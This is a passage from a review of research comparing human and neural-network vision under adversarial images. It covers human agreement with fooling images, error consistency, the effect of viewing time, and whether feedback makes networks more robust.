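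The group's learning experiments tested people on unaltered photographs, which more fully answers the objection that the enhanced photographs were simply better pictures. Beginners learned to tell apart four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or two kinds of colon tissue. Some practised with pictures that were easy and strongly enhanced at first, then became harder and closer to the originals. On the final test, their accuracy was 60 per cent for moths and 47 per cent for skin lesions, compared with 47 and 38 per cent for people who had practised on ordinary pictures. Guessing would give 25 per cent in both tasks. Across the three tasks, practising with enhanced pictures raised people's margin above chance by 33 to 72 per cent, and they finished their practice 20 to 23 per cent sooner.

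Enhancing the pictures, without choosing easier ones, raised the scores to 58 per cent for moths and 45 per cent for skin lesions. The network had evidently strengthened features that beginners could then use in ordinary photographs, such as the spots on a moth's wings. But practising on unaltered photographs that the network rated as easy, in shuffled order, worked just as well. Part of the benefit may therefore come from seeing clear examples, whether they are enhanced or selected.

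### Where robustified networks and people still disagree

A network can find image changes that influence people and still place the boundary between two classes differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for such differences in four robustified networks. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two of the networks disagreed, with one favouring "lion", for example, and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two networks' answers with no time limit.

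Each network's answers matched people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority answer of the other viewers matched a person's choice about 86 per cent of the time. Even on pictures where all ten viewers agreed, the networks did no better than chance.

The 50 per cent average counts less against the networks than it seems to, because viewers could choose only between two networks' answers for each picture. They always sided with one of them, so the four networks' scores had to average about 50 per cent. The finding is that no network came out ahead. In a simulation, a network that judged the pictures as people do would have scored between 85 and 88 per cent.

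A fairer measure comes from 17 robustified networks that the researchers hadn't used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual viewers 67 per cent of the time on average, while viewers agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time. The more robust networks agreed with viewers no more often than the less robust ones.

These results are compatible with the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, because adversarial training controls how a network responds near ordinary photographs, and the generated pictures need not be near any. Reznik and colleagues also used networks trained against L-infinity perturbations, which Gaziv and colleagues had found significantly worse at steering people than networks trained with an L2 budget. But the results rule out the simple claim that robustness makes a network see as we do.

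Recordings from monkeys support the same conclusion. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, measured whether the same pictures were clear or doubtful examples of a class for both networks and monkeys. For each pair of classes, they found the combination of neurons or network units that best separated the two, and used it to score how strongly each picture resembled one class or the other. The scores from two monkeys had a correlation of about 0.57. The average correlation between monkeys and networks was 0.29 for standard networks and 0.27 for adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained networks had a correlation of 0.69 with one another, so they had learned a similar way of separating the classes, which differed from the monkeys' way.

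People need not have become robust through adversarial training, and Gaziv and colleagues don't claim that they did. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) reports that networks also became harder to fool when they were trained to match human brain responses to pictures. Responses from a later visual area gave more protection than responses from V1. Matching the networks to random signals, or to brain responses to the wrong pictures, protected them less.

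## The view that agreement between people and networks depends on the test

Sceptics think that when a person and a network give a picture the same wrong name, the experiment itself may have produced the agreement, which need not mean that they processed the picture in the same way. People who have to choose from a short list may pick the network's answer because the alternatives are worse, or because the experimenter used pictures that look a little like that answer. The fullest version of this argument concerns experiments in which the pictures stayed on the screen until the viewer answered.

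### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone told people online about a machine that names pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers. In seven of the eight experiments, people had to guess which answer the machine had given. In the other, they had to say what the picture was. The experiments had 1,800 participants in all.

Five experiments used "fooling images". To make one, a program randomly changes an abstract pattern and keeps the changes that raise a network's confidence in a label, until the network classifies a round golden blob as a bagel, for example. The other three experiments used altered pictures of real things: handwritten digits with up to 14 per cent of their pixels changed, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects, such as an orange with a texture that made a network classify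 it as a power drill.

Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people, and how many images, showed more agreement with the network than guessing would produce. Dujmović and colleagues later worked out the average agreement for every experiment, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

| Pictures and choice | People above chance | Images above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
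|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 patterns: network's label or a random one | 98% | 94% | 74% | 50% |
| Same patterns: network's first or second choice | 91% | 71% | 62% | 50% |
| Same patterns: 48 labels | 88% | 79% | 10% | 2% |
| Same patterns: 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 81% | 10% | 2% |
| 8 images like television static: pick the one that fits a label | 81% | 100% | 29% | 12.5% |
| 100 altered digits: nine other digits | 89% | 73% | 16% | 11% |
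| 22 photographs with a noisy patch: two labels | 87% | 100% | 73% | 50% |
| 106 computer models of objects: two labels | 83% | 78% | 60% | 50% |

The first two columns of figures suggest that nearly everyone can tell which label the network gave an image, but the third suggests that people usually can't unless they have only two labels to choose from.

### Many people who agree a little

The figures differ so much because a slight tendency in each person to agree with the network can put most people above chance. If everyone had a 16 per cent chance of matching the network on each of the 100 digits, about 89 per cent of people would score above the guessing rate of 11 per cent. Zhou and Firestone found about the same share of people above that rate.

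The threshold for agreement was even lower with 48 labels. Guessing would produce one match on average, so anyone with two or more matches counted as agreeing with the network, as did half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45 per cent of blindfolded people would count as agreeing. None of the 335 real participants in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on at least half the images.

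A few images also accounted for much of the agreement. When Dujmović and colleagues analysed the "What is this?" experiment image by image, they found only one image for which most people chose the network's label. The label was "chainlink fence", and the image looks like one. People's answers peaked clearly at the network's label for only eight of the 48 images, and on average that label ranked about tenth in people's preferences. In the other 48-label experiment it ranked about ninth, although it was among people's top five answers for 63 per cent of the images.

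Zhou and Firestone had good evidence that people do better than chance, and Dujmović and colleagues don't dispute it. But "better than chance" is a much weaker claim than the "general agreement" Zhou and Firestone described.

### Changing the labels, the pictures and the attack

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments, with about 200 people in each, to see what the agreement depended on.

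In the first experiment, people chose from four labels for each of ten of the 48 patterns. When the other three labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8 per cent of the time. When those labels shared some obvious feature with the pattern, this fell to 28.5 per cent; guessing would give 25 per cent. For a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, for instance, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. The network had 1,000 labels to choose from and was more than 99 per cent confident in its label.

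The researchers then compared different fooling images for the same label. The program that made the images had produced five for each label, and a separate group of 100 people picked the best and worst likeness. When the wrong labels on offer were random, other viewers agreed with the network well above chance on the best images and significantly below chance on the worst, although the network was equally confident about both.

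Agreement also depended on the type of attack. With ten labels to choose from, it averaged 26 per cent on patterns made to fool networks trained on photographs, but was close to the chance level of 10 per cent on patterns made to fool networks trained on handwritten digits. Dujmović and colleagues also made their own static-like images by starting from random pixels and following a network's gradient. People shown three of these images and asked to pick the one that matched a label did no better than chance, and no single image scored significantly above chance.

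In the last experiment, at least nine of ten networks had given the same label to each of the 20 images. If these images contained something that any good visual system picks up, people should have agreed with the networks more often. They agreed well above chance when the wrong labels were random, but slightly below chance when the wrong labels were competitive.

That final result is less damaging than it looks, because the choice of wrong labels can lower agreement as easily as raise it. The researchers chose competitive labels by asking 20 people what each image looked like and using their answers as a guide. They had also removed any image that showed the object in the label. It isn't surprising, then, that viewers preferred labels based on other viewers' answers. The experiment shows that people see something else in these images more readily than they see the network's answer, but it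 doesn't show that they see nothing of the network's answer.

### How a weak hint becomes a wrong answer

The list of answers can change how often a viewer agrees with a network, even when the viewer sees the same thing each time. Suppose the network labels an image a bagel, but the viewer sees only a round, golden blob and can rule out 38 of the 48 labels. A viewer who guesses among the remaining ten will match the network 10 per cent of the time. If the experimenter offers only the network's label and a random alternative, the viewer can usually rule out the alternative, and agreement rises to about 90 per cent. If the experimenter offers the network's label and three others from the plausible ten, agreement falls to 25 per cent, which is chance.

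With two labels, real viewers scored 74 per cent rather than 90, presumably because some images gave them no useful hint. But the pattern is close enough to the data to support Dujmović and colleagues' explanation that people made educated guesses from features such as colour and curvature.

Zhou and Firestone anticipated part of this objection. They point out that a network also has to choose from a list of labels, none of which means "looks like a bagel but isn't one". People can see that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is a dog. If a network's output could include that distinction, its answer might seem less strange. Zhou and Firestone add that a network's high confidence can be misleading, because the network's last step exaggerates the best label's lead over the others.

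This is a good defence of the claim that people and networks respond to some of the same features, but it involves accepting that the experiments don't show people mistaking one thing for another. Zhou and Firestone say that their viewers probably didn't recognise most of the images in the ordinary sense.

### Performance and competence

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Chaz Firestone developed this defence into a general rule for comparing people with machines. Firestone separates what a system knows or can do (its competence) from what it does in a particular test (its performance). Babies, for example, stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they know something about gravity and drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

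Firestone advises giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. The article cites Dujmović and colleagues only in passing and doesn't answer their criticisms. However, its claim about fooling images is more modest than the 2019 paper's. It says that the labels for "at least some" of them may not be so odd.

Funke, Borowski and colleagues give an example of an unfair test in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021). Earlier researchers had cropped photographs until people could only just name the object. Cropping or blurring the pictures slightly more reduced recognition by 71 percentage points for people but only 14 for machines, so the researchers concluded that people rely on features that machines lack. But they had used people's answers to choose the crops. When Funke and colleagues used a network's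 answers instead, the network's confidence in the right label fell by 99 points. People and the network needed different fragments, but both failed abruptly when those fragments became too small.

Fair tests can also confirm a difference between people and networks. Firestone's example was judging whether two shapes are the same. On one such problem, people needed about six examples, while small networks without feedback connections still performed at chance after a million. Some researchers concluded that the task may need feedback. Funke and colleagues then trained ResNet50, a much deeper network that also lacks feedback, on 28,000 examples per problem, and it reached high accuracy. With only 1,000 examples, it was still less accurate on these problems than on others. A network's failure may therefore be due to its size or training, even when the test looks fair.

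Comparisons can also be unfair to machines if human performance is overestimated. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences* calls this bias "anthropofabulation". Anyone who assumes, without testing, that people are never fooled by adversarial images risks the same mistake.

### Do people and networks make mistakes on the same pictures?

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by checking whether people and networks get the same pictures wrong. The usual measure is error consistency:

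$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures that both viewers get right or both get wrong, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Two viewers who are each right 80 per cent of the time would by chance both be right or both be wrong on 68 per cent of pictures. If the observed share is 84 per cent, the score is 0.5.

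Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, reanalysed tests in which people and 52 networks named distorted photographs. They recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the trials to see how stable the scores were. People's mistakes were reliably more like other people's than like any network's. Differences between networks were much less certain, and each network's margin of error overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The researchers recommend tests with at least 1,000 trials and accuracies of about 75 per cent.

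Similar accuracy matters because two systems can't share many mistakes if one of them makes very few. Suppose people name 90 per cent of a set of adversarial images correctly and the attacked network names 10 per cent. Even if the network failed on every image that people got wrong, the score could not exceed about 0.02. The measure also doesn't take into account which wrong name each of them gave, so a low score on adversarial images would be almost no evidence about whether a perturbation makes people more likely to choose the network's answer.

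In *Humans Beat Deep Networks at Recognizing Objects in Unusual Poses* (2024), Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues showed people objects in unusual poses, such as upside down. When they limited the exposure time, people's accuracy fell to the level of the networks, but people still made different mistakes from networks without feedback connections. In *Error consistency between humans and machines as a function of presentation duration* (2024), Klein varied masked exposures from 8.3 to 266 milliseconds and found that people's consistency with one another was already stable at 16.6 milliseconds.

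When people briefly saw photographs of objects in unusual poses, they were as inaccurate as the networks but made different errors. This is some evidence against the idea that a brief look makes human vision work like a feedforward network. *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* (2025) also found a difference in how people and networks read charts, with networks' errors resembling one another's more than they resembled people's.

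### What this means for the 70-millisecond experiment

Elsayed and colleagues avoided several of the problems that Dujmović and colleagues found in the 2019 experiments. They chose pictures that fooled networks, without checking whether people saw a resemblance to the target. They also paired similar classes, such as cats with dogs, so viewers could not rule out one answer as easily as they could rule out "pinwheel" for a golden blob. The flip condition controls for most of the damage noise does to a picture, and the false condition shows that the perturbation influences which wrong answer people give.

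Neither condition addresses the problem of the forced choice. The false condition is the most open to this criticism, because a viewer who clearly sees an aeroplane still has to answer "cat" or "dog". A faint hint of either is enough to decide the answer, even if the viewer saw no animal. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes, where a few thin lines or one long curve might provide that hint.

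The extra errors in the adversarial condition could also come from guesses, though they are harder to dismiss because viewers could have given the right answer. The gap of 4 to 9 percentage points in error rates between adversarial and flipped pictures would appear if viewers had no idea what they had seen on 8 to 18 per cent of trials and the perturbation determined their guess on every one of those trials, even if it had no effect on the others.

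Dujmović and colleagues read the experiment in much this way. They accept that the effect is real and that people may be sensitive to some of the fragile features that networks use, but they stress how small it is compared with the effect on networks. Firestone takes a more favourable view and considers brief exposure a fair way to impose a machine's limits on people. But ordinary networks have nothing equivalent to viewing time, as Funke and colleagues note, so it is hard to say which exposure would be fair.

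Offering viewers a third button for "neither", or asking them to name the picture in their own words, would help to show whether a perturbation makes them mistake the picture for something else or only hints at which of two answers to pick. If viewers still called a perturbed aeroplane a dog, the forced choice could not be the reason.

The criticism is much weaker against the experiments with robustified networks, in which viewers chose from nine animals and about 60 per cent of their answers matched the target. If viewers were only using a hint to rule out animals and then guessing among the rest, they would have to narrow the nine to fewer than two, on average, to match the target that often.

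## Does longer viewing remove the effect?

If feedback corrects errors from the first pass of visual processing, adversarial images should affect people less the longer they look. The other views don't predict this, because faint image statistics remain for as long as the picture is on screen, and a perturbation made with a robustified network may change what the picture shows.

The best-known evidence that people recover with longer viewing is the 2018 survey, in which 13 people looked at one picture for as long as they liked. Better measurements are available, but from experiments that also used different masks, networks and tasks. The perturbation budgets in this table are L-infinity norms out of 255 unless marked L2.

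| Experiment | Exposure | Mask | Source of the perturbation | Budget | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues, right answer available | 63 or 71 ms | Yes | Ten standard networks | 32 | 4 to 9 points more errors than with the perturbation upside down |
| Elsayed and colleagues, both answers wrong | 63 or 71 ms | Yes | Ten standard networks | 40 | Chose the targeted class more than half the time |
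| Veerabadran and colleagues, cats and dogs | No limit | No | Standard networks | 32 | 4.6 points more errors |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, pairs of pictures | No limit | No | Six standard networks | 2 to 16 | Chose the predicted picture 3 to 7 points more often than chance |
| Gaziv and colleagues, main experiment | 200 ms | No | Robustified ResNet50 | L2 of 30 | About 90% of answers no longer matched the original photograph |
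| Gaziv and colleagues, follow-up | 17 to 800 ms | No | Standard and robustified ResNet50s | L2 of 20 | Little change with exposure |

### Cats and dogs with no time limit

In a control experiment, SI-5, Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog part of the 2018 experiment online with 50 people and no time limit. People got 13.5 per cent of the adversarial pictures wrong, compared with 8.9 per cent of the control pictures. This gap of 4.6 percentage points is within the range of 4 to 9 points for brief, masked exposure. Taken at face value, these results show that unlimited time removed little of the effect.

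The gap with unlimited time is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.001), but its size is uncertain. The reported t-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1.7 to 7.5 points. If the gap with brief exposure was 6.5 points, the middle of its range, then unlimited time reduced it by about 2 points, with a margin of error of about 4, so the effect may have grown slightly or almost vanished.

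The two experiments also differed in more than viewing time. The range of 4 to 9 points combines three pairs of classes, while the untimed control used only one. The 2018 viewers were in a laboratory, and the online viewers used their own screens. The online viewers may not all have taken a long look, since people working through pictures at home may answer within a second even with no time limit.

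An error rate of 8.9 per cent is also high for telling cats from dogs without time pressure. Some viewers may have clicked without paying attention, which would add errors in both conditions and slightly narrow the gap between them. The perturbation may also have damaged the pictures even when it was not aligned with the photograph.

Veerabadran and colleagues take the gap under untimed viewing as a sign that some of the 2018 effect may have come from the perturbation hiding features of the image rather than pulling viewers towards the wrong class. Longer viewing can't bring back hidden features.

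That caution is sensible, but the control can't show whether the perturbation hid features of the true class or pulled people toward another class. Errors that persist without a time limit are evidence of hidden features only if a real pull would fade with longer viewing. In Experiments 2 to 4, the same researchers found that a pull persisted in untimed viewing, even with much smaller perturbations. An untimed version of the false condition would have been more useful, because hiding parts of an aeroplane wouldn't lead people to choose "dog" over "cat".

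### Robustified perturbations from 17 to 800 milliseconds

Gaziv and colleagues varied the exposure time directly. In a follow-up described in the supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, they showed some of their untargeted images for between 17 and 800 milliseconds. The images came from the standard network and all three robustified ones. They also showed clean pictures for comparison.

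The supplement plots how often people's answers differed from the original label, without listing the values, and describes the rates as "largely stable". The effects the researchers first measured at 200 milliseconds persisted at the longest exposures, and the rates rose modestly or not at all at shorter exposures.

This is good evidence that people don't recover from robustified perturbations by looking a little longer. According to *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), people normally move their eyes about every 200 to 250 milliseconds, so Gaziv and colleagues' viewers had time to look at three or four parts of the picture in 800 milliseconds. If the perturbation has effectively redrawn a dog as a cat, though, there is no reason to expect people to see the dog when they look more closely.

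The follow-up is less informative about feedback because it used no mask. Feedback had time to act even after a 17-millisecond flash, so showing the picture for longer may have given the brain little extra time to process it.

It also cannot show whether people recover from the perturbations of standard networks, because those perturbations had almost no effect at 200 milliseconds.

### How quickly people recognise ordinary pictures

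If people recover from adversarial images in the same way as they come to recognise ordinary ones, most of the recovery should happen early. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, people were right 92.8 per cent of the time when they saw each picture for two seconds, and about 85 per cent of the time when they saw it for 100 milliseconds.

Exposures with a mask give a similar result. In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, Kul and Wills (2026) asked 25 people to sort photographs of everyday objects into ten categories. They were right 86 per cent of the time at 50 milliseconds and 92 per cent at 200. Comparing only exposures of 100 milliseconds or more could therefore miss most of the change.

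Some pictures take much longer to recognize. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) collected 200,382 answers from 2,647 people about 4,771 photographs. Each photograph appeared for 17 to 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds, followed by a mask. Viewers then chose among 50 names with no time limit. The researchers defined a picture's minimum viewing time as the shortest exposure at which at least half of the viewers named the object correctly. Most photographs needed little time, but those with poor lighting or partly hidden objects tended to need more. In a smaller laboratory version, people who saw a picture for 10 seconds almost always named the object correctly.

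Mayo and colleagues also measured how large a one-step perturbation had to be to fool a standard ResNet50 on each photograph. Much smaller perturbations fooled the model on the photographs that people needed longest to recognise. A set with many hard photographs will therefore tend to produce more errors at brief exposures, show more improvement with time, and be easier to attack, which complicates any comparison between experiments. A fair test therefore needs the same photographs at every exposure.

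Their viewers also tended to be more accurate when they answered quickly, although nobody had to hurry. This fits the suggestion that many of the slow answers in the 2018 experiment were guesses.

### People could recover without any feedback

If an experiment showed that adversarial images cause fewer extra errors as exposure increases, that result alone would not show that feedback is responsible, because a viewer who simply collects more evidence would improve in the same way.

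In an illustration with invented numbers, a viewer decides whether a picture shows a cat or a dog. In each unit of time, the picture supplies an average of one unit of evidence for the true class, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The viewer adds up the evidence and chooses the class with more. After time $t$, the average total is $t$ and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{t}$, so the viewer is wrong with probability $\Phi(-\sqrt{t})$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

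Now add a perturbation that supplies 0.3 units of evidence for the wrong class in each unit of time. The net evidence falls to 0.7, and the extra errors due to the perturbation are

$$\Phi(-0.7\sqrt{t})-\Phi(-\sqrt{t}).$$

| Viewing time $t$ | Errors on clean pictures | Errors on perturbed pictures | Extra errors | Choice of the targeted class when both answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 24.2% | 8.3 points | 62% |
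| 4 | 2.3% | 8.1% | 5.8 points | 73% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 1.8% | 1.7 points | 82% |

With longer viewing, the extra errors almost disappear, even though nothing corrects the first impression and the perturbation's effect is as strong at the end as at the beginning. The viewer recovers only because more evidence for the true class accumulates, which makes the total less and less likely to favor the wrong class.

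Whether the effect shrinks with longer viewing also depends on how it is measured. The difference in error rates between perturbed and clean pictures falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percentage points, but the ratio of those rates rises from about 1.5 to about 13.

The last column of the table is for a picture like the perturbed aeroplane, where the object itself gives no evidence for either answer. The perturbation's small contributions add up because no other evidence opposes them, and viewers choose the targeted class more often the longer they look. So the same model predicts that longer viewing will weaken the effect when the right answer is available and strengthen it when both answers are wrong.

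*Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* describes drift-diffusion models, a well-established type of model in which a running total changes randomly until it reaches a boundary and triggers a decision. These models reproduce how people trade speed for accuracy, but they can't take a picture as input.

RTNet, a network described in *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, draws a fresh set of connection strengths at each time step, so repeated feedforward passes over the same picture can produce slightly different outputs. A separate part of the model accumulates those outputs. Researchers could test the argument without human viewers by attacking RTNet with adversarial images and measuring whether more passes reduce the number of errors.

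An accumulator has to store its running total, and in a brain that probably requires some recurrent activity. But it doesn't have to send signals back to the visual areas or compare the first impression with the picture, so this recurrent activity isn't the kind of feedback that the researchers who ran the 2018 experiment had in mind.

The example is too simple to describe real viewers. If people kept adding up independent evidence indefinitely, even a very weak perturbation would eventually decide nearly every choice between two wrong answers. In Veerabadran and colleagues' Experiment 4, people had unlimited time but chose the predicted picture only 52 per cent of the time at the smallest perturbation budget. They may have stopped collecting evidence early, or some of the noise may have stayed constant, in which case averaging over time would not remove it.

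### What else changes with exposure

People can also recover by moving their eyes. Below about 250 milliseconds, they have time to look at only one place, but with a longer exposure they can look directly at a cat's ears and then its muzzle. If the perturbation is strong in one place and weak in another, a second look may help them identify the animal. This would be a real form of robustness, but engineers could imitate it by giving a feedforward network several views of the picture.

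Longer exposure also gives people time to direct their attention to the object and ignore a patch of speckle in the background. Attention is hard to separate from feedback, because the brain directs it partly by sending signals back to the visual areas.

In a masked experiment, the mask follows the picture, so a longer exposure also delays the mask. This gives the viewer more time both to see the picture and to process it without interference. In an unmasked experiment, a longer exposure changes the time for processing without interference much less.

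Researchers also disagree about which exposures limit feedback. Kul and Wills chose 200 milliseconds partly because they think human vision is still mostly feedforward at that point, and they expected the mask to limit feedback further. But feedback reaches the first visual areas well before 200 milliseconds.

Klein and colleagues tested whether short exposures make people behave more like networks. They showed viewers noisy or blurred photographs for 8.3 to 267 milliseconds, followed each with a mask, and allowed only 800 milliseconds to answer on a touchscreen. If later processing makes people differ from networks, the two should make the most similar mistakes at some short exposure that is long enough for people to recognise the picture but too short for later processing to change their answers.

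The researchers found no such peak. The error consistency between people and networks never exceeded 0.4, a value already found in experiments with longer exposures. The images weren't adversarial, and the masks may have let some feedback through. Still, the result is consistent with the experiment on objects in unusual poses, in which people given little time and feedforward networks also made different mistakes.

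### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would keep the four conditions from 2018 and show the same photographs for 35, 70, 140 and 200 milliseconds, each followed by a mask. All these exposures are too short for a useful eye movement, and an eye tracker could confirm that viewers kept their eyes still. Trials at 800 milliseconds, in which only some viewers may move their eyes, would show how much moving their eyes helps.

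Each viewer should see each photograph only once, because someone who has had a clear look at a perturbed photograph of a cat may remember it. Kul and Wills, however, showed every picture at both exposure times and found no sign that repetition improved accuracy.

Some trials should keep the exposure at 70 milliseconds and delay only the mask, which gives the brain more time to process the picture without showing it for longer. The time for answering also needs to be fixed. In *SATBench* (2022), 148 people heard a beep at a set delay after each picture appeared, and only answers given close to the beep counted. The same method would prevent viewers from taking longer over adversarial pictures than others.

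The researchers would also need to keep the error rate from falling to almost zero at long exposures. They could dim the pictures more as exposure increases, so that people always get about 16 per cent of the clean ones wrong. If dimming weakens the object and the perturbation equally, the evidence model predicts 8.3 points of extra errors at every exposure. If the extra errors still fell with longer exposure, something other than accumulated evidence must be weakening the perturbation.

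The false condition would be a useful second test. Viewers should choose the targeted class more often with longer exposure if they only accumulate evidence, but that rate should move back towards 50 per cent if feedback removes the perturbation's influence.

A return to 50 per cent could also occur because people who clearly see an aeroplane press the same button every time. Showing two versions of the aeroplane and asking which looks more like a dog would reduce this problem. Veerabadran and colleagues have already used pairs of pictures in brief, masked versions of their experiments.

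Detecting a 3-point fall in the gap between adversarial and control pictures from one exposure to another would take about 180 people for an 80 per cent chance of success. That is more people than the earlier experiments used. The estimate assumes that the gap varies between people at each exposure as much as it did in the untimed control, where its standard deviation was about 10 points. More trials per person would reduce the number of people needed.

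Even if the effect clearly fell with longer viewing, feedback might not be the cause, because attention could also weaken the effect. To test feedback, researchers would have to disrupt it while keeping exposure the same, for example by applying magnetic pulses to the early visual areas after the first signals have passed. If feedback protects viewers, the pulses should make them choose the perturbation's target more often, not just make more errors of every kind.

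Recordings from a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, like those of Kar and colleagues, could also separate the two accounts. If feedback corrects a first impression of a dog, blocking the feedback should delay or prevent the switch to "cat". Under the accumulation account, there should be no switch, because IT activity should favour "cat" on average from the start, and later decision areas should average out the noise.

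## Does feedback make artificial networks harder to fool?

If feedback protects people from adversarial images, adding it to a network should make the network harder to fool. This is easier to test than the claim about people, because an experimenter can switch off a network's feedback and compute attacks directly against the network, instead of relying on attacks made for other models to transfer.

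### How a recurrent network runs

A feedforward network passes a picture through each layer once. A recurrent network applies the same layers to the same picture over several time steps. From the second step on, a layer also receives signals from the step before, either from its own output (a sideways connection) or from later layers (a top-down connection). For one layer with sideways connections, the activity after step $t$ is

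$$h_t = f(Wx + U h_{t-1}), \qquad h_0 = 0.$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $W$ contains the ordinary connection strengths, $U$ contains the sideways connection strengths, and $f$ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. A top-down connection adds a similar term for the output of later layers. At the first step no signals have come back yet, so the network behaves like a feedforward one.

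Written out in full, three steps give

$$h_3 = f\big(Wx + U f(Wx + U f(Wx))\big).$$

This formula describes a feedforward network with three layers that share their weights and each receive the picture. Any recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps can be unrolled in this way, so a deep enough feedforward network could compute the same answers, though it would usually need more weights. Unrolling also helps attackers, because they can then compute the gradient with respect to the pixels as they would for any other network.

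### Half-hidden objects: size matters more than feedback

Maniquet and colleagues tested 15 networks on the same kinds of hidden, cluttered and scrambled objects that they had shown to people. Nine had sideways connections, top-down connections or both, and ran for five time steps. The other six were feedforward, and the researchers had deepened two of these until they had about as many weights as large recurrent networks from the same families.

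Accuracy rose with the number of weights (correlation 0.69), and the link was stronger in the hard conditions (0.75) than in the easy ones (0.55). Once the researchers controlled for size, recurrence made no significant difference (p = 0.34). The most accurate network was VGG16, a feedforward design with 110 million weights.

A modest benefit of recurrence could easily go undetected with only 15 networks. The result also depends on measuring size in weights. A recurrent network reuses its weights, so if size is measured in units instead, recurrence improves accuracy without making the network larger. That may matter more for brains, whose size is limited by the skull, than for artificial networks, to which engineers can add layers.

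The researchers also compared how often people and networks confused each category with each of the others. Larger recurrent networks matched people's confusions less well than smaller ones (correlation −0.84), while feedforward networks showed no significant trend with size. Recurrent networks matched people better on trials without a mask than on masked trials, as expected if they resemble people who have time to use feedback. But feedforward networks matched people better than recurrent ones did on both kinds of trial.

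None of these pictures was adversarial. Feedback might help a network when an attacker alters the pixels, even if it doesn't help when a bus is half hidden.

### Random noise is a poor stand-in for an attack

*Deep Feedback Models* (Calhas and Oliveira, 2025) comes closer by altering the pixels, but it uses random noise and common faults such as blur, not adversarial attacks. Its networks send high-level output back to the input over five steps, and each update is weaker than the last so that the network settles.

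On small ImageNet photographs, the feedback network classified 41.8 per cent correctly and its feedforward counterpart 36.3 per cent. With the strongest noise, the figures were 27.8 and 26.0 per cent. The feedback network was more accurate at every noise level, but the strongest noise reduced its accuracy more, by about 14 points compared with 10.

The study's best idea was a control that ran the same number of steps with the feedback signal set to zero. On retinal photographs with eight kinds of fault, a standard ResNet50 averaged 0.683 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect performance gives 1. Repeating the steps without feedback gave 0.688, and adding feedback gave 0.697. Feedback therefore helped slightly more than extra computation alone.

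A network's ability to cope with random noise is weak evidence that it can resist an attack. Suppose its preference for "dog" over "cat" is a weighted sum $w\cdot x$ of $n$ pixel values. A perturbation of L2 length $r$ aimed along $w$ changes the sum by $r\|w\|$, but a random one of the same length typically changes it by only about $r\|w\|/\sqrt{n}$, because the effects of its changes to individual pixels mostly cancel out. For a colour picture 224 pixels square, the aimed perturbation is almost 400 times as effective as the random one.

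### How a defence can hide the gradient

An attack that follows the gradient can only measure robustness if the gradient points toward changes that could fool the network. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the network receives it. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. The network then looks robust, even though an attacker with a budget of 16 could push nearly every value across a rounding boundary and change what the network receives by 32.

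An attacker who knows about the rounding can bypass it with backward pass differentiable approximation, which applies the rounding as usual but ignores it when computing the gradient. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026) uses this method, along with an attack that unrolls the defence, on an image-compression system that refines its output while in use. An earlier study of that defence had left the defence out of its attack, which assumes that the attacker doesn't know it exists. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* makes the related point that an attack on a network whose units compete to give the answer has to follow the network's real decision rule rather than a convenient substitute.

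Recurrence can obscure a network's gradients even when nobody intends it. In the unrolled network, each later step multiplies the first step's part of the gradient by some factor. If the factor is a half, that part shrinks about 2,000-fold in a twelve-step network. If the factor is large or varies a lot, the gradient may point in quite different directions for almost identical pictures.

A simple check is to compare a stronger attack with a weaker one. An attacker with more knowledge or more steps can always do what a weaker one would. So if the stronger attack does less damage within the same limit on perturbation size, it has missed the best perturbation, and the network is less robust than its score suggests.

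### Networks with feedback under attack

Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, built the kind of correction that the feedback view needs. After a first pass, their network uses its provisional answer to generate the features it would expect from such a picture. It then moves the actual features part of the way towards the expected ones and tries again:

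$$\hat{h}_{t+1} = \hat{h}_t + \eta\,(g_{t+1} - \hat{h}_t).$$

Here $\hat{h}_t$ denotes the features at step $t$, $g_{t+1}$ the generated features, and $\eta$ the size of the move. If the first answer fits the picture, little changes.

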